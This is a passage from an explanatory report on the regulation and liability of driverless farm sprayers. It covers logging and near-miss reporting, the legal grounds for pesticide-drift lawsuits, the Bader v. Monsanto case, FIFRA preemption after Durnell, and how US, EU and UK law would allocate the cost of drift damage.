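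With logs, regulators could detect more breaches, including those that hurt nobody. Suppose a regulator checks the logs for a random 5 percent of spraying days, and an operator exceeds the wind limit on 20 days in a season. The regulator has a 64 percent chance of catching at least one of those breaches. Under the complaint system in the example, the chance of a fine over the same 20 days is about 8 percent, even if every breach damages a neighbor's crop.

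### Black boxes and near-miss reports

John Shutske and other safety experts have urged California to require black-box recording of near misses on autonomous farm machines, along with clear virtual boundaries and rules for notifying workers. One of the state's options for supervising these machines would require companies to report accidents and near misses promptly. Rob Carrion, who represents an operating engineers' union, told the Standards Board that this information would lead to better decisions.

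Agtonomy's chief financial officer, Karen Carte, objected that the staff's proposals would add procedures and delays that don't suit the pace of farm technology. Peter Ansel of the California Farm Bureau called the approach restrictive and risk-averse. These objections are stronger against approval before use than against recording, because a recorder doesn't delay a sale and the agency doesn't have to read every file. The Alpine injunction sensibly requires the company to store its logs and produce them when an official asks.

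Compulsory near-miss reports are harder to design. A tractor that stops for a worker 50 feet away has worked as intended, and if every detection counted as a near miss, Monarch's tractors alone would have produced thousands of reports a month. A workable definition might cover only cases where a person was inside the exclusion zone while a nozzle was open, or where someone had to use the emergency stop.

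To keep companies from hiding near misses, regulators could promise not to penalize those that companies report promptly, while still penalizing those they conceal. This would forgive some real breaches, but that seems worthwhile for a technology with so few records, provided the promise excludes cases in which somebody got hurt.

Requiring near-miss reports only from driverless machines would also be unfair, because they would look more dangerous than tractors with drivers, whose near misses nobody records. Fitting the same recorders to a sample of conventional sprayers would give regulators a baseline for comparison.

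A recorder can't log a person its sensors failed to detect, so if a sprayer passes a picker hidden behind leaves, the log will show nothing unusual. Workers and neighbors would need their own way to report, such as a phone number and a machine number painted on the sprayer. The machine number would also help with drift, since not knowing who sprayed is one of the reasons growers give for not reporting it.

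## Deciding who pays for the damage

Fines go to the government, so a neighbor whose crop dies has to recover the loss separately, from an insurer, by agreement or in court.

A contractor leases a driverless sprayer from its manufacturer and uses it to treat a farmer's pasture with 2,4-D, a herbicide that is very damaging to grapevines. The label forbids spraying in wind above 10 mph. The sprayer follows its map exactly, but the tank shelters the wind sensor, so the software reads 7 mph when the wind is 14 mph and blowing toward a vineyard. The vineyard's owner loses $300,000.

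### Four ways to sue over drift

Lashmet and Zetzsche's *50-State Survey* reports that drift lawsuits generally rest on negligence. The owner must prove that the defendant had a duty to take care and failed to do so, that this failure caused the damage, and how much the damage amounts to. The contractor clearly had a duty and exceeded the wind limit. In many states, breaking a safety rule counts as negligence unless the defendant has a good excuse. The contractor would blame the sensor, and a court would have to decide whether a careful contractor would have relied on it alone when a cheap handheld meter would have exposed the error. The excuse would be stronger if the manufacturer had told customers that they didn't need a separate check.

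Trespass protects a landowner's exclusive possession of the land. Traditionally it requires only an intentional, unauthorized entry, with no proof of damage, so it is attractive to an organic grower whose plants look healthy but carry residue. In *Johnson v. Paynesville Farmers Union Cooperative Oil Company* (2012), organic farmers in Minnesota sued a cooperative whose pesticides had repeatedly drifted onto their fields. The state's supreme court held that trespass requires a person or a solid object to enter the land, and that drift doesn't qualify because it interferes with how owners use their land, not with their possession of it.

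The farmers also claimed damages for fields they had taken out of organic production after the drift, and they lost most of that claim too. The court read the federal organic rule they relied on as covering what a farmer applies, not what drifts in from neighboring land. It allowed their other negligence and nuisance claims to proceed.

Washington State does allow trespass claims over airborne particles, but only if the defendant acted intentionally, could foresee the invasion and caused substantial damage. In the vineyard case, the contractor meant to spray the pasture but didn't know the spray was crossing the boundary, so trespass is a weak claim in either state. The claim would be much stronger if the sprayer itself had driven into the vines.

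Nuisance requires a substantial and unreasonable interference with the use or enjoyment of land, and killing someone's vines is certainly substantial. But the owner usually also has to show that the defendant acted intentionally or carelessly, or was doing something abnormally dangerous, so nuisance adds little to a negligence claim over one accident. It is more useful against a neighbor whose spray drifts every summer, because a court can order the neighbor to change how they spray as well as pay compensation. Every state has a right-to-farm law that limits nuisance suits against farms, though many of these laws don't protect careless or illegal operations.

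Strict liability makes the defendant pay without any proof of carelessness. The leading case is *Langan v. Valicopters* (1977), in which insecticide from a helicopter drifted onto a family's organic vegetables in Washington's Yakima Valley. The family lost its organic certification for those crops, and a jury awarded $5,500. The state's supreme court upheld the award after weighing six things:

- how likely the activity is to cause harm
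- how serious the harm would be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- whether the activity is in common use
- whether it suits the place
- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger

The court concluded that care could not eliminate drift. It also found that aerial spraying was not in common use, because only a few hundred aircraft did it, regardless of how many farms they treated. It accepted that pesticides are valuable, but thought that the people who benefit from them should bear the cost of drift, rather than an innocent neighbor.

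Under this rule, the contractor would have to pay for the vineyard even if relying on the sensor was reasonable. Few states apply it, though. Lashmet and Zetzsche found that eight of about 27 jurisdictions that had addressed the question imposed strict liability for aerial spraying. Oregon imposes it for aerial but not ground spraying. The count may also overstate current law, since it includes Louisiana because of a 1957 decision, and in 1996 the state's legislature limited the relevant category to pile driving and blasting. The argument about common use will also weaken as spray drones become more common.

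### When the landowner hires a contractor

The farmer in the example never touched the sprayer. Landowners in most states are not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, with an exception for inherently dangerous work. Lashmet and Zetzsche counted 16 jurisdictions that applied the exception to aerial spraying, out of about 20 that had considered the question.

"Inherently dangerous" is a lower standard than the one in *Langan*. It makes the landowner share liability for the contractor's negligence, but the plaintiff still has to prove that negligence. Alabama treats aerial spraying as inherently dangerous but does not impose strict liability for it. If a court found that the contractor had reasonably trusted the sensor, the landowner would owe nothing under this exception.

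Some states have been moving away from the exception. In 1971 the Arkansas Supreme Court considered a case in which a crop duster's landing gear struck and killed a farm employee, and it said that aviation had become too common to count as inherently dangerous. In 2014 an Arkansas appeals court relied on that decision to protect a landowner from a claim over herbicide. That reasoning is hard to follow, because herbicide does not become less harmful to a neighboring crop when flying becomes routine. A Georgia court reached the opposite result in 2011 because it looked at how likely the spray was to spread.

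Fewer courts have ruled on ground sprayers, and their decisions conflict. In 1939, a Massachusetts court held a tree farmer liable for a contractor's ground spraying. But in the 1990s, a federal court applying Kansas law decided that spraying herbicide from the ground in a farming area was not inherently dangerous. A farmer who leases the sprayer and runs it personally can't use the contractor rule.

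### Bader Farms v. Monsanto

The claims so far are mainly against the people who sprayed or hired the sprayer. A Missouri peach grower instead sued the companies whose product gave other farmers a reason to spray.

In 2015 Monsanto began selling cotton seed that tolerated dicamba before the EPA had approved any dicamba herbicide for use over the growing crop. Older dicamba products evaporated easily, and spraying them over crops during the growing season was illegal. Monsanto wrote to farmers about this and put a pink notice on every bag of seed, but many farmers sprayed anyway. By July 2016, people in one corner of Missouri had filed 115 drift complaints. Monsanto also started selling dicamba-tolerant soybeans that year, and the EPA approved the company's less volatile herbicide in November.

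Bader Farms, whose owner runs the state's largest peach orchard, sued Monsanto and BASF. BASF had worked on the dicamba system and received a payment for every acre planted with the seed. In its appeal brief, Bader Farms (2021) argued that the companies knew farmers would spray illegally and expected the damage to help them sell more seed, because neighbors would buy it to protect their crops. Monsanto had run a marketing campaign about "protection from your neighbor."

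In early 2020, a jury awarded Bader Farms $15 million in compensation and $250 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $60 million. In *Bader Farms, Inc. v. Monsanto Company* (2022), the Eighth Circuit addressed three main objections to the compensation.

Nobody could say whose dicamba had hit the peach trees at Bader Farms. Laboratory tests couldn't detect dicamba at the concentrations involved, as the defendant companies had admitted to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri before the trial, so the farm relied on an expert's opinion about the damage. The appeals court held that Bader Farms didn't need to identify the herbicide, because its complaint was about the seed. Without seed that could survive dicamba, the neighbors would have had no reason to spray it in summer, and Monsanto was the only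 company selling such seed.

The second objection, which Monsanto (2021) put first in its brief, was that other people's illegal spraying had broken the chain of causation. The court agreed with the trial judge that the harm was "foreseeable and in fact foreseen." A slideshow at the meeting where Monsanto decided to launch the seed had listed illegal spraying as a risk.

Foreseeability alone was not enough to make the companies liable. They pointed to an earlier case in which Arkansas counties sued the makers of cold medicine over the cost of methamphetamine that criminals made from the medicine. The medicine makers won even though they knew about this. The court found two differences. Monsanto had some control over the farmers through its seed licenses, while the medicine makers had none over the criminals. Also, people could treat a cold without making methamphetamine, but in 2015 farmers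 couldn't get the main benefit of the seed without spraying illegally.

The third objection was to the amount of the award. Missouri usually measures damage to fruit trees by the fall in the value of the land, but Bader Farms owned only the trees, so the court allowed lost profits instead. The orchard's peach revenue had averaged about $2.3 million a year, so the $15 million award equaled about six and a half years of revenue. An economist had put the total loss at $20.9 million.

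The court also held BASF jointly liable for the compensation because it had conspired to increase seed sales by enabling illegal spraying. It threw out the punitive damages because the jury had not assessed each company separately.

Monsanto then settled. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Judgment on Remand* (2023) states that the companies had paid all the compensation with interest by January 2023, and it dismissed what was left of the case against BASF. In *Bader Farms, Inc. v. BASF Corporation* (2024), the Eighth Circuit reversed the dismissal and ordered a trial on BASF's share of the punitive damages, though it acknowledged the share might be zero. No result of that trial had been found by early December 2026.

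Bader's was one of more than 100 similar lawsuits. In June 2020, Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, said it would pay up to $400 million to settle the rest, according to Insurance Journal's *Bayer, BASF Win New Trial on $60 Million Damage Award in Weedkiller* (2022).

### When federal pesticide law blocks a claim

For 2015 and 2016, Bader Farms based its claims on the sale of the seed. Federal law can block claims about a herbicide's label. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and a legal duty that a jury enforces can count as a state requirement.

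Heartland Health Research Alliance (2026), which studies herbicides and health, wrote that courts had rejected this defense in most recent pesticide cases, including cases about drift. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court made the defense much stronger in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that FIFRA blocked his claim because the EPA had approved the label without that warning and Monsanto could not add one without the agency's permission.

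The two dissenting justices thought Missouri was only repeating FIFRA's existing duty to include any warning needed to protect health. Lawyers call such a state claim "parallel," meaning that a breach of the state duty would also breach the federal one, as the National Agricultural Law Center explains. The majority answered that this comparison was too general, because the EPA decides which specific warnings a label needs. The majority also thought it unfair to punish a company for using the label the government required.

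*Durnell* was about cancer warnings, but its reasoning probably covers drift warnings too, because the EPA also decides whether a label adequately protects the environment. An owner who argued that the 2,4-D label should have warned more strongly about vineyards would now find it hard to win.

Claims other than failure to warn should survive. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), Texas peanut farmers sued over a herbicide that had damaged their own crops. The Supreme Court held that FIFRA did not block claims about defective design, careless testing or broken promises, because those claims don't impose labeling requirements. Durnell's jury had rejected his design and negligence claims, leaving only the warning claim, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims*. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims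 for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects the Durnell decision to defeat the main theory in thousands of cases. Some Roundup claims can still reach a jury, and Monsanto won the first trial after the ruling by a unanimous verdict in Missouri, according to High Plains Journal's *Monsanto wins unanimous jury verdict in first Roundup trial since Supreme Court* (2026).

In a future case like Bader, the jury would need to consider the design and failure-to-warn theories separately. The Bader jury could find for the grower if the companies had failed either to design a safe system or to warn of its risks. A court might now have to throw out such a verdict if the warning theory concerned a herbicide's label and the jury didn't specify which theory it relied on.

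*Durnell* gives the contractor little protection, because a duty to spray carefully is not a labeling requirement and states can still regulate how people use pesticides. It should not protect the machine maker or software supplier either, even if they programmed the label's 10 mph limit exactly as written, because the label doesn't stop a manufacturer from setting the nozzles to close at 8 mph to allow for sensor error.

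### What changes when nobody is driving

When a person is driving the machine, a negligence case is mostly about what the driver did at the time. In the vineyard case, the decisive mistake may have been made years earlier, when an engineer chose where to mount a sensor on every machine.

That makes product liability more important. In most American states, the seller of a defective product is liable for injury or damage to other property, including a commercial crop, even if the victim never bought the product. In theory the owner doesn't have to prove carelessness. In practice, a claim about design often depends on whether the maker could have used a reasonable, safer alternative, such as a sensor on a short mast. The owner's chances against each company would be roughly these:

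| Defendant | Owner's best argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Sprayed above the wind limit and relied on one sensor | May have had good reason to trust it, outside a strict-liability state |
| Farmer | Hired someone to do inherently dangerous work | Most of the cases concern aircraft, and the owner must still prove negligence |
| Machine maker | Put the sensor behind the tank when a mast would have worked | May blame poor maintenance or a part the contractor added |
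| Software supplier | Accepted a reading that nearby weather stations contradicted | A court may not treat software alone as a product |
| Pesticide maker | Sold a herbicide too prone to drift for use near vines | The label's wind limit was there to prevent this accident |

The contractor is the easiest to sue, and the machine maker is probably the best second defendant. If the software came built into the sprayer, the maker is responsible for the finished machine, including any defective parts. A separate claim against the software supplier is less certain because American courts disagree about when software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed where they concerned its design.

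A manufacturer could defend its design by showing that it followed the ISO standards. That would be evidence of care but wouldn't settle the case, especially since those standards leave the reliability of wind sensing to the manufacturer.

*Bader* could matter a great deal to companies that keep control of machines after selling or leasing them. Monsanto's control came from its power to withdraw licenses from farmers who sprayed illegally. A company that can read a sprayer's wind data, update its software and shut it down remotely has far more control. If its records showed that customers regularly overrode the wind limit, it would struggle to argue that it was not responsible for their misuse.

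The second half of the *Bader* reasoning fits driverless sprayers less well. They can operate legally, so their main benefit doesn't depend on misuse. That could change if a company advertised round-the-clock spraying for a product that is illegal to apply at night, such as over-the-top dicamba.

Software that learns makes it harder to tell whose mistake caused the damage. Basu, Omotubora and colleagues (2018), in *Legal framework for small autonomous agricultural robots*, give the example of a designer who assumes that weeds usually grow near walls and a farmer whose weeds are all in the middle of the field. If the robot keeps learning after the sale, its behavior depends on the designer's assumptions and data as well as the farmer's data. The vineyard owner would need an expert to separate their effects, and the company being sued may hold most of the records.

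The sprayer's logs could still help the owner. Comparing them with readings from an independent weather station could show that the contractor sprayed in a 14 mph wind even though the machine recorded 7 mph.

### The new European directive and commercial crops

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Member states had until that date to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products, although a big enough software update can make an old machine count as new.

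The new directive treats software as a product whether it comes inside a machine, as a download or through the cloud. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that it introduces in a later update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product is defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The machinery rules on pesticide drift could count as such rules.

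None of this would help the vineyard owner, because the directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as a commercial crop. Only individuals can claim, so a vineyard run as a company would also be ruled out. A neighbor whose vegetable garden died could claim, and so could a picker who fell ill.

The vineyard owner would have to use national law, which varies. French law holds whoever has custody of a thing liable for the damage it does, without proof of fault. A proposed EU directive on AI liability would have made fault easier to prove in countries where the owner has to prove it, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

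The United Kingdom still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which it passed to carry out the old European directive:

| | New EU directive | UK Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Always a product, apart from the open-source exemption | Not mentioned; probably covered when built into a machine |
| Damaged property | Excluded if used only for professional purposes | Covered only if of a type meant for private use and mainly used that way |
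| Minimum claim for property | None | More than £275 |
| Proving the defect | Courts can order disclosure and sometimes presume a defect | The victim has to prove it, under the ordinary rules of evidence |

The difference could matter to a couple who grow a few rows of vines and sell some of their wine. They could claim for damage to the vines under the directive, because their use is not exclusively professional, but under the UK Act they would have to show that it was mainly private. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began reviewing the Act in 2025.

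A British commercial grower would normally sue for negligence or nuisance. The 1868 case *Rylands v. Fletcher* established strict liability in English law for dangerous things that escape from land, but later decisions have confined the rule to extraordinary uses of land, and spraying a field is unlikely to count as one. Basu and colleagues found no special liability regime for farm robots and thought the parties could divide the risk by contract.

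### Whether the operator should always pay

Making the operator strictly liable is the simplest rule for the neighbor, who would not need to prove that anyone was careless or find out who wrote the software. It also places liability on the party that chooses the chemical, the field and the day. The objection is that this gives manufacturers too little reason to prevent harm. If the contractor always pays for damage to a vineyard, the company that put the sensor behind the tank pays nothing, even if the sensor's position caused the damage.

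The usual reply is that contracts and insurance pass the cost back to the manufacturer. Suppose the badly placed sensor causes an average of $1,000 in drift damage per sprayer each year, and a mast that prevents it adds $200 a year to the machine's cost. An operator who has to pay for damage should be willing to pay up to $1,000 a year more for the safer sprayer, so the manufacturer should fit the mast.

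That works only if buyers can tell which sprayer is safer. If they can't, the manufacturer that fits the mast just has a more expensive product. Insurance has the same problem. If half of all sprayers have the mast and insurers can't tell them apart, every operator's premium has to cover an average of $500 in damage, and an operator who buys the better machine saves nothing on insurance. The reply is right in theory, but it is weak in practice for now because complaint records rarely show whether a machine was driverless, let alone which model it was.

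Contracts can also shift the cost to someone who didn't cause the damage. A lease might require the contractor to reimburse the manufacturer for any drift claim, whatever caused it. The vineyard owner can still sue the manufacturer, because the owner never signed the lease. But if the owner wins and the clause is enforceable, the contractor ultimately pays. A large contractor might negotiate that clause away, but a farmer leasing one sprayer probably couldn't.

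The operator may not have the money, either. Farm liability policies often exclude damage from chemical drift, or limit cover for it, unless the farmer buys extra. If the contractor has $100,000 of drift cover and few assets, making the contractor alone strictly liable leaves the vineyard owner $200,000 short.

Making only the manufacturer liable would be no better, because an operator who never paid for drift would have less reason to check the wind or wait for a calmer day. It could also worry insurers, because the same badly placed sensor on 250 sprayers could ruin several vineyards in one windy week, while a driver who misjudges the wind may ruin one. Still, only the manufacturer can fix all 250 sprayers at once.

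Britain's 2018 law on self-driving cars is a useful model. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The law applies to roads and other public places, so it doesn't cover a sprayer in a field. A farm version could make the operator's insurer pay the neighbor promptly, up to a compulsory minimum level of cover. It should also give the insurer access to the machine's logs and forbid lease terms that waive the insurer's claim against the manufacturer. Insurers would then have both the data and a financial reason to find out which sprayers measure the wind incorrectly.
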